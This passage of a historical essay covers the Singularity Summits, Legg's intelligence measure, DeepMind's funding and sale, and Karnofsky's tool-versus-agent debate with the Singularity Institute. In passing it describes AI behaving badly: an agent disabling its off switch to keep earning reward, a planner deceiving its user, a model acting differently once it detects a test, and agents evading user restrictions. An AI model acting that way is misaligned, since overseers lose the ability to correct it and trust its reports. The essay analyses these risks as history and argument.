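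There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent people also favour simplicity. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but a person who gave that answer on a test would be marked wrong.

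Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, an agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it should alternate. The second is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives nothing on this turn but more than five times as much over two turns. The third is chess. The first two come from Legg and Hutter's paper, but the numbers in the table are invented.

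| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess computer's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |

The chess computer scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The learner can't play chess at all, but it scores 0.8/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.116, more than 400 times as much. Legg and Hutter wanted this result. They argue that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low general intelligence because it is useless at everything else.

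Nobody can calculate the real score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. At the summit Legg presented a practical substitute, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. An attendee's notes, Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), call his talk the most interesting of the weekend and record that the test used more than 1,000 environments. Legg said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

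Legg and Veness published the finished version a year later in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their test generates random programs in a language with eight basic commands, treats each program as an environment, and averages the rewards an agent collects. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating their complexity. Each program also runs a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

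Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as the researchers expected, from one that ignores its observations at the bottom to MC-AIXI, which approximates Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, at the top. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs.

The most damaging criticism concerns the language in which the programs are written. In the example above, a language with a one-bit command for chess would give chess a weight of 1/2, and the chess computer would easily beat the learner. Bill Hibbard, who had complained about the choice of speakers in 2006, pressed this problem in 2009. Legg and Veness accepted that bad languages exist but hoped that any simple and natural one would give sensible results, as the first one they tried had done. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015),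 Jan Leike and Hutter criticised Hutter's own definition much more harshly, showing that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of language. Leike later did alignment research at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn.

The weighting is also a problem. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Most of what people want from AGI, such as curing a disease or running a power grid, involves the more complex environments, which barely affect the score.

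The measure counts reward and ignores what the reward is for, which matters for safety. An agent that disables its off switch to keep collecting reward will score as more intelligent than an otherwise identical agent that lets people switch it off. Omohundro had warned about that incentive in 2007. Bayesian Investor saw a more direct danger, that somebody would breed programs by keeping the ones with the highest scores. With enough computing power, this could produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". In the same notes, Bayesian Investor suggested that the test could also help people prepare for AI, since a rising trend in scores might show roughly when machines would overtake people.

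The definition predated the summit by three years, so the summit can't have prompted it. The rush of work in the week before the talk suggests that the invitation at least gave Legg a deadline for the test.

### The approach to Thiel

Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and Hodson calls his lecture "an alibi" for a minute with Thiel. Thiel was a suitable target because he had said at the previous summit that he feared the Singularity would come too late, and few other people with that much money cared when it came.

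Legg already knew people around the Singularity Institute. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's account, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the two of them to Thiel. Hassabis had been one of the best young chess players in the world and knew that Thiel loved the game. To make an impression at a party at Thiel's house, he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same nominal value but very different strengths, rather than pitching a company. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) repeats what he told the New York Times: "I was preparing for that meeting for a year." Thiel invited the founders back the next day.

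Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest at their first pitch meeting, although Thiel had never invested outside the United States. According to AI Book Review, Thiel was unenthusiastic about the location and remarked that investing in British AI was like investing in Cambodia.

Reports of the size of Thiel's investment differ slightly. Hodson writes that DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. That was roughly $2.2 million at the exchange rate of late 2010, which agrees with the New York Times figure of about $2.25 million. Mallaby told the podcaster Ferriss (2026) that Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2 million for half of the company, which could be the same investment, rounded.

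Founders Fund became less keen to invest as the sums grew. Its partner Luke Nosek sat on DeepMind's board and came back from London excited after every meeting, but the partners who stayed in California kept asking what the product was. This exasperated Hassabis, who thought that AGI would transform every product. Nosek promised that the firm would lead the third round, but it declined at the last minute, though it still put some money in. By late 2012 Thiel thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, which finds the second complaint bizarre.

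Tallinn's investment fund made a useful contribution to DeepMind in its second and third funding rounds, but he took no part in the first and did not get the company started. The fund ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, worth around $6 million when Google bought it.

### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Thiel supplied 70% of the first round, and it isn't clear who else would have. The venture capitalists on stage at the 2009 summit had shown little interest in AI. Thiel's own partners had doubts about a company their firm already half owned, and an investor with no prior interest in AGI would probably have raised the same doubts at the first meeting and declined to invest.

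Hassabis put a year of effort into getting on stage at this conference, and he knew his alternatives better than any historian does. This is further evidence that an email would probably not have been enough.

But the right comparison is with a world in which the institute existed but held no summits. Legg would still have known Yudkowsky, who would still have known Thiel, a donor to the institute since 2006. The introduction could have happened privately. Hassabis would also have kept trying. He had wanted to build such a machine since he was about 17, Mallaby told Ferriss, and he had already founded and closed one company. Other people put up the remaining £600,000 of the first round, so Thiel wasn't the only person willing to back him.

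In 2012 an image-recognition program called AlexNet led companies to compete for AI researchers, and within two years Google, Facebook and Elon Musk were all trying to buy DeepMind. Founders who could not raise £2 million for AGI in 2010 could very likely have raised it in 2013.

DeepMind would therefore probably have found money without the summit, perhaps a year or two later, but the delay might have hurt it badly. Hodson thinks that DeepMind's greatest accomplishment may have been to hire talented people early, many of them in Europe, where the American technology giants were not yet looking. If DeepMind had started in 2012, it would have had to outbid those giants. It is reasonable to credit the summit with DeepMind's head start, though much less so with its existence.

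### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson and $650 million according to Mallaby. Accounts differ on whether Hassabis had to sell. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. According to Millicosm's retelling of Mallaby, Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Both may be right, since a company can have enough money to stay open but far too little to build AGI. Mallaby estimates that Google spent nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next decade.

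Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also bargained over safety, which had been a founding condition of DeepMind, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement during the year before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

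For a start-up with no product these were remarkable terms, and they show that the founders took the dangers seriously when doing so could have cost them money. But the terms did not last. Millicosm calls the plan for oversight "a complete failure", because the oversight committee no longer exists, Google has completely absorbed DeepMind, and the combined company sells military technology to the government. The agreement on AGI may never have been tested, since DeepMind had not yet built AGI, but it was of little value because it ended before it was needed.

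Hodson also counted the staff's personal loyalty to Hassabis among the company's protections against Google. That protection has weakened as well. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of departures. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

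### OpenAI and Anthropic

Hassabis had hoped that the best AI developers would all work on one team, an idea that people at DeepMind sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of "the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI. The Singularity Institute had argued in 2006 that careful people should be the first to build advanced AI, and DeepMind was now trying to do that as a company.

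The plan depended on other people agreeing that DeepMind was the careful group. Musk, who owned a small stake, did not want Google to control the technology. He had argued about it with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. To avoid hard feelings after the sale, Hassabis invited Musk onto the oversight committee, which met at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to discuss safety and help prevent a race to build AI. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. In Mallaby's telling, they then used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis by backing a rival, OpenAI, which Musk founded in 2015 with Sam Altman and several others.

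OpenAI's founders also said that they wanted AI to benefit everyone, but some of their staff came to doubt that OpenAI was careful enough. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its chief executive was Dario Amodei, who had doubted the Singularity Institute's arguments ten years earlier, and Tallinn led its first round of investment. The founders of three companies had now each given safety as a reason for building AI themselves.

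The summit had less influence on each later event in this history. Musk might have started an AI company without DeepMind to react against, and the people who left OpenAI could have joined a university or Google. The summit helped DeepMind start early, and DeepMind's sale gave OpenAI's founders one of their reasons for starting OpenAI.

The 2006 argument assumed that a careful group could move quickly without making its rivals speed up. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is evidence against that. Anthropic had built a similar chatbot but had not released it, and the chatbot's existence seems to have been enough to make a competitor rush. According to *Book review*, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release it, and brought out ChatGPT rather hastily in response. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime".

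The argument became a public dispute about Anthropic in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The critics object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own. The signatories included Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, who had spoken at the summits of 2011 and 2012, and some people who want AI development to go faster. The history of DeepMind and OpenAI supports the critics' case. Every time a group decided that it had to build AI because the others were reckless, it became one more competitor, and its promises gave way under commercial pressure.

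Anthropic's defenders assume that somebody will build the technology anyway. They argue that if the company stopped, less worried developers would lead the field, and its safety researchers would lose access to the most capable models, which they most need to study. They also argue that a promise to pause does little good if nobody else pauses. The defenders can also point to what the company has done. It gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, and had no right to veto their reports. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which fits the defenders' claim that one company can't slow the field by itself.

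Hypocrisy is the weaker charge. A person can sincerely believe that a technology is dangerous and that it is better to be among its builders, and profiting from the technology doesn't make their warning false. A careful company's effect on other companies matters more. The ChatGPT episode suggests that it can hurry them, though OpenAI would presumably have released a chatbot before long anyway. A little evidence points the other way, since OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, including METR, about a month after Anthropic did. But letting assessors in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so it is a poor guide to whether rivals would follow Anthropic in a longer delay.

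## GiveWell's evaluation of the Singularity Institute, 2010–2012

Holden Karnofsky was probably the Singularity Institute's most careful outside critic. GiveWell, which he and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007, concentrated on areas such as international aid. Some of its readers kept asking about the institute, so Karnofsky answered them on GiveWell's blog on 29 June 2010. He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He said he would attend that year's summit to learn more.

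Karnofsky explained his views in writing several times over the next six years, which makes him a good test of whether the summits persuaded anybody. In 2012 he argued at length against funding the institute, and by 2016 he was helping to fund it.

### The interviews of 2011

Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and pressed them on how few of the impressive people connected with it, such as summit speakers, explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to achieve that mission. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as their two biggest endorsements. He also asked whether existing donors should keep giving and whether the institute could use much more money. The staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding.

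Karnofsky wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise. If the institute had rare insights into AGI, he said, it should be able to turn some of them into products in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff worried that this might help somebody build an unfriendly AI, but Karnofsky doubted that the risk outweighed the benefits. Later developments supported their worry. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about translation.

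Three months later Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn, and they published an edited record of the call and the emails that followed as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient looks for a cure even if it is too early to expect one. Karnofsky thought the situation was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research and said its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He also valued the summit as a place to spread these ideas.

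Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what people expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He found the institute's talk of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought the most likely outcome was that "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He also suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is. Tallinn instead expected such insights to come from neuroscientists, AGI start-ups and possibly Google. Both guesses were good, since the important work came from Google and from start-ups such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

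### A friendly machine that nobody can test

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. Amodei was one of the people who commented on a draft. The essay explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute and raised three objections to its ideas. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

His first objection was that a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed a superintelligent machine with a utility function meant to be good for people, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching it on would turn out about as badly as switching on an unfriendly one. The designers might have chosen the wrong values or specified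 the right ones incorrectly. The machine might also have a flawed picture of the world that caused trouble only after it had made large changes. By the institute's own account, even a small error of any of these kinds could be fatal.

Karnofsky had no tight argument for his figure, but based it on a general belief that complicated plans usually fail unless people can try them out, see what goes wrong and adjust. The institute seemed to be planning a single enormous bet on an untested theory.

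Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was hard but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 excellent people would fail. He argued that human values, and the brain that holds them, are complicated but not infinitely so. He also denied that he was using proofs to escape uncertainty. Proving that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself would make success possible, he said, but would not make the AI safe, because most goals that sound fine would still lead the AI to kill everyone. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that the objection depended on there being something safer to build, and that if every approach is dangerous, research that reduces the danger somewhat is still worth having.

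Nobody has run Karnofsky's experiment, so his 90% remains untested. But he was right about how people would try to make AI safe. Developers in 2026 train a model, test it, release it, find out what it does wrong and train it again, rather than writing down a utility function, proving things about it and switching the machine on. This has worked tolerably well on systems whose mistakes people can survive. That record is less reassuring about a much more capable system, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it, and because Yudkowsky's concern was always a mistake people would have no chance to correct.

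### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He used Google Maps as his example. It is far better than a person at planning routes, but it only displays the best route, and the user decides whether to follow it. It has no reason to trick anybody. He called such a program a tool and distinguished it from an agent, which acts on its conclusions. Both begin in the same way:

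1. Calculate which action A would do most to increase some quantity P, given the data D.
2. A tool then explains A and its likely consequences to the user. An agent carries out A.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the one that acts. Karnofsky thought they could separate them in most or all modern software, and probably in AGI too. A very intelligent tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make most earlier research on Friendly AI unnecessary.

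Karnofsky had already discussed the idea with Tallinn in 2011. On the phone he said that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could report them instead of acting. In an email two days later he described a machine that became far better than people at prediction, practically overnight, without ever rewriting its own code. Tallinn had not considered this before, and after a day's thought he objected that the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program that queried the predictor for an action and then carried it out. His example was a master program that repeatedly queried the predictor for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered with a two-line program that takes some data and a hypothetical action, predicts what would happen, and prints the prediction. He agreed that such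 a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the car, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

In his official reply in June 2012, Yudkowsky argued that tools have hidden dangers too. A useful planner needs a criterion for choosing what to tell its user. If it picks plans that make the user happy, it could talk the user into taking drugs. If it picks plans whose results the user would call good, it might give a false explanation to get the user to act. And if it recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check the reason. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that "math-with-the-wrong-shape" goes wrong in much the same way whether people call it a tool or an agent,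 though he did not deny some difference in safety.

He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not having discussed the idea, since none of the well-known figures in AI had proposed tools. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and Hibbard and Goertzel each had their own solution, which they considered obvious. Another objection was that most software did not work as Karnofsky supposed. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so even if six competing teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh may build an agent.

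The most accurate forecast came from a commenter who worked as a systems administrator. Whenever this person wrote a program that answered a question reliably, the next step was to let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called the move from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", and had learned from long experience of errors to make it carefully.

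Language models went through the same stages. The first version of ChatGPT was close to Karnofsky's tool. It could discuss nearly anything, but it only produced text and showed no sign of trying to do more. People who had assumed that such general ability required an agent were wrong. Developers then wrote Tallinn's master program, a loop that carries out the model's suggestions and reports the results back to it. By 2026, millions of people were letting agents send their email, buy things for them and change their code. Reasonable people did find this tempting, because an assistant that finishes a job is more useful than one that explains how to do it.

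Karnofsky was right that a powerful tool was possible, and the institute should have taken the idea more seriously before he raised it, but he was wrong to expect that people would stop at building tools. He had considered that a programmer might release an agent anyway, but assumed that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety research. The companies that sell agents also employ many of the safety researchers.

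The two men also disagreed about whether people would understand how an advanced program reached its answers. Karnofsky expected a tool to show its reasoning. Yudkowsky pointed out that the winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like blended 107 algorithms, which would make its recommendations hard to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of inspecting it. Today's models are much closer to Yudkowsky's description. They can write out their reasoning, which helps, but what they write does not always match the process that produced the answer.

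Karnofsky's most outdated view is about how programmers would build AGI. He wrote to Tallinn that people had usually made computers superhuman at a task by working out the right method themselves, and he doubted that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level, given only the rules. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing instead of a simulated world.

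### One scenario among many

The third objection was that the institute's argument depended on too many assumptions all being true. Karnofsky did not number them, but his criticisms suggest about six: AGI arrives in a sudden jump; lesser AI has not transformed the world by then; the machine reaches that level by rewriting its own code; it has a goal that is separate from its general ability; the institute's theory applies to the way the machine is built; and the builders use the theory. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 12%.

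He thought that friendliness might come with intelligence. The makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, judged its intelligence by its helpfulness, so making it more intelligent meant making it better at doing what people wanted. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Muehlhauser replied that the institute did not depend on a hard takeoff, despite its name and Yudkowsky's extensive writing on the subject. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that people would need them to have acceptable goals, and that somebody ought to specialise in the problem. He added that an expert team could judge which research would still be useful as the technology changed. Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms did not apply to a broader mission. But he thought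 it made the institute harder to evaluate, since almost anything could count as progress, so a donor would need much more confidence in the team.

Most of the six assumptions have turned out false so far. AI has improved over years rather than overnight, and people have directed the process, though AI now does a growing share of the work. Language model developers have used little of the institute's mathematics. Karnofsky was partly right about friendliness, because the training that makes a model useful also makes it polite and fairly obliging.

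Yet Karnofsky's 90% forecast failed. Alignment, the question of whether AI systems have goals that suit people, is now central for every leading developer, and capable agents still get round restrictions that their users plainly wanted them to respect. Karnofsky had shown that one scenario was unlikely and concluded that the problem it illustrated probably did not matter. That doesn't follow, because many other scenarios lead to the same problem. Amodei now runs a company that spends heavily on the problem, and his doubts in 2011 have held up better if they were about the institute's theory than if they were about the problem itself.

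### Famous speakers as evidence

The rest of the critique was about the institute itself. Karnofsky found few signs that its staff were unusually competent, though they believed themselves to be unusually rational. Muehlhauser conceded much of this and was already making reforms.

The summits counted against the institute in Karnofsky's evaluation. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive supporters, but after watching them speak at summits he concluded that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want all innovation to go faster, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with both, and suspected that they supported the institute because of the summit, or to get people interested in ambitious technology, rather than because they cared about Friendly AI.

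Muehlhauser presented the summit as one of the institute's main achievements because it had attracted people who went on to contribute, such as Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, a donor who had joined the board. Karnofsky answered that he had enjoyed the summit but did not consider it nearly enough. His judgement was reasonable, since the summit's most famous speakers did not share its organisers' main concern.

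### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because if the future of humanity was at stake, even a tiny chance of success would make the institute the best charity in the world.

Karnofsky called this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, multiplying it by any probability you can honestly assign makes paying seem worthwhile. The reasoning must be flawed, since anyone could rob you this way by naming a bigger number. The institute's staff agreed. They told Karnofsky that other people might use such arguments on the institute's behalf, but that they themselves did not.

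The dispute was therefore about which arguments count as muggings. In August 2010 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued with Karnofsky about this in the comments on GiveWell's blog. One vote in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voters are being mugged. Beckstead considered a 1% cut in the risk of extinction more important than a good election result, so he argued that a 1 in 10 million chance of that cut should not count as a mugging either. Such a chance lowers the risk by one in a billion on average, and he believed a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do that much.

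Karnofsky replied that low probabilities did not bother him. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. He objected to acting when he had no real idea of the probability and his only reason was that he could not conceive of a number small enough to justify refusing. Beckstead suggested setting a minimum probability. For example, someone may not know how likely the price of copper is to soar over 30 years, but can be confident that the chance is at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky answered that he could not confidently set any minimum for the institute's chance of success.

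Beckstead seems right that vague probabilities can have firm lower limits, but Karnofsky was right that somebody has to justify the limit, and the size of the potential benefit does not justify it.

He later gave a mathematical version of his view. Suppose that the true benefits of charitable projects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever unit is convenient. Somebody estimates a project's benefit at X, and the estimate is so rough that its typical error is also X. Bayes's rule then gives the benefit that a sensible person should expect:

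expected benefit = X / (X² + 1)

For an estimate of 1, the answer is 0.5. For an estimate of 10 it is about 0.1, and for 100 it is about 0.01. Bigger claims should impress us less if they are also proportionately less reliable. This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, under which enormous benefits almost never happen. If a few projects have done thousands of times more good than the average, large estimates should be discounted less.

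### Salamon's calculation

Salamon's closing talk at the 2009 summit made an argument of this kind. According to The New Atlantis, she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion, went quickly through some more arithmetic, and concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the subject and fund the institute. A reader commenting on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) quoted a transcript in which she estimated that half a day of work, or $100, saved "something like 800 lives". She also warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much.

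Her starting numbers and her result determine what the steps in between must have come to.

- A 7% chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives.
- At 800 lives per $100, each dollar saves eight.
- Each dollar must therefore remove about one part in 61 million of the risk.
- The institute was spending around $500,000 a year. At that rate it would save 4 million lives a year on average, by reducing the risk from 7% to about 6.94%.

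The last line sounds modest, and someone who thinks the institute was nearly alone in working on the problem might well believe it. The figure of eight lives per dollar is the same claim, though it sounds absurd. The claim is also far bolder than Beckstead's. Eight lives out of 7 billion is a reduction in risk of slightly more than one in a billion, so by Salamon's figure one dollar achieves what Beckstead hoped a lifetime of donations would.

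Karnofsky would have objected to her figure of one part in 61 million, because the size of the danger doesn't show whether this particular charity could reduce it, and nobody had ever observed spending make AI safer. He would not have objected to the 7 billion people, and probably not to the 7%, since he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk.

He also doubted that the effect was positive. If the institute's work had a 55% chance of reducing the risk by the amount Salamon's estimate requires and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount, a dollar would save 0.8 lives on average instead of eight. At even odds it would save none on average, and if harm were more likely than help, as Karnofsky argued in 2012, it would cause deaths on average. Salamon's figure was also for the effect of an extra $100, but in February 2011 the staff had no immediate plans for extra money. Even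 Tallinn, a donor, thought that they had enough for what they were doing.

Another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, gives a similar calculation in full. It assumes that the risk from AI is 10% and that 100 good papers, costing $100,000 each, would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. Spending $10 million would then reduce the risk by 3 percentage points, or three in a billion per dollar. The post converts this to "a little over two" lives per dollar, but for 7 billion people the correct figure is 21. Its author was suspicious of the result because it was so large. A tenfold error is easy to miss in a calculation like this, because both answers look equally incredible and nobody has any experience to check them against.

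People could at least investigate the 30% figure by asking researchers what would change their minds, which makes it better than a Pascal's mugging. Salamon's calculation was also better than one, because she gave a definite risk and did not rely on an infinitesimal chance, but its most important number was a guess about her own employer.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By September 2016, Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of a GiveWell project and is now called Coefficient Giving. That month, he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that he had changed his views on AI risk, effective altruism, and how to recognise a promising project. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account, explains how his views changed.

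He later thought that his main mistake in 2012 had been to assume that any really important subject has a community of qualified people who understand it. Since hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute, he inferred that they had a strong argument against it and weren't bothering to state it. He guessed that the argument rested on the difference between tools and agents.

After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that there was no argument for dismissing the subject. Their colleagues had no particular reason for doing so, and were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as the institute, but more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a good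 deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The critics' arguments did not convince Karnofsky, and none that he saw used his point about tools. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

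Technical progress also weakened his case for tools. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He had known in 2012 that both developments were possible but had thought them unlikely.

Karnofsky still rejected Pascal's mugging arguments, but he decided that the people he respected in this community were not making them. *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records one of the conversations that persuaded him. He began it by saying that he was interested in global catastrophes generally and saw no sharp line between those and extinction. He found that the institute's researchers usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He had also studied the history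 of philanthropy and found more huge successes than he expected, often without the steady feedback he had considered essential, which meant that the bell curve in his own formula had been too narrow.

The summits play a very small part in this account. Open Philanthropy records that Karnofsky attended the 2011 summit, but links to a 2010 post in which he said he would go that year. He may have gone to both or misremembered the date. He mentions the summit as an example of spending time with people he found interesting, and adds that he strongly doubted he should give their ideas much weight. He had met several of them in 2007, before he had any connection with the conference. Even if he heard their argument at the summit, he accepted it only four years later, after a book and a different conference, so his case is poor evidence of the summit's influence.

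He may have slightly underestimated the summits' influence on him. They gave him more contact with the community, and without that he might have paid less attention when experts began to take the subject seriously. But GiveWell's readers were already asking him about the institute, so he would very likely have looked into it anyway.

### The money that followed

Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of AI safety grants in 2015, and in 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, although MIRI's research had not convinced it. MIRI had submitted five recent papers and results that it considered among its best. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Amodei, and hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about voting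 in 2010, now worked for Open Philanthropy and led the investigation.

The reviewers found most of the work technically competent but unimpressive, with one clear exception. In total, it was about what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which progress since then has made look likely. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its authors. This may be true, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell good research from bad.

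Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because its own assessment might be wrong, and partly to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else was paying attention. In 2012 Karnofsky had wanted evidence of achievements before he would support the institute. MIRI had already done this early work by then, but he had not recognised it as an achievement because he did not yet believe in the problem.

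Other organisations got much more funding. Karnofsky directed hundreds of millions of dollars towards reducing existential risks from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, as Coefficient Giving notes, and joined Anthropic the following year.

Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI had done some harm, because the way MIRI talked about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It did not mention the summits as a cause. But they had been the institute's most public activity for seven years, and they presented its warnings alongside talks about living forever, so they probably contributed to the harm.

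## How the summits and LessWrong recruited people

Few established AI researchers took the Singularity Institute seriously, so it had to find talented people early and train them itself. A typical recruit heard of the institute through a summit or a blog, read and argued on LessWrong for some months, and then spent a few weeks in California as an intern or visiting fellow. A few later got jobs at the institute. The summits were the most visible part of this route, but the blog seems to have brought in more of the people who stayed.

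### Why Yudkowsky wrote about bias

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He also spent some years trying to interest people in AI more directly, without success. In Read the Sequences' *Rationality*, an essay on what different causes have in common, he wrote that after years of "bogging down" he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he could not find the people he needed and decided to develop them himself.

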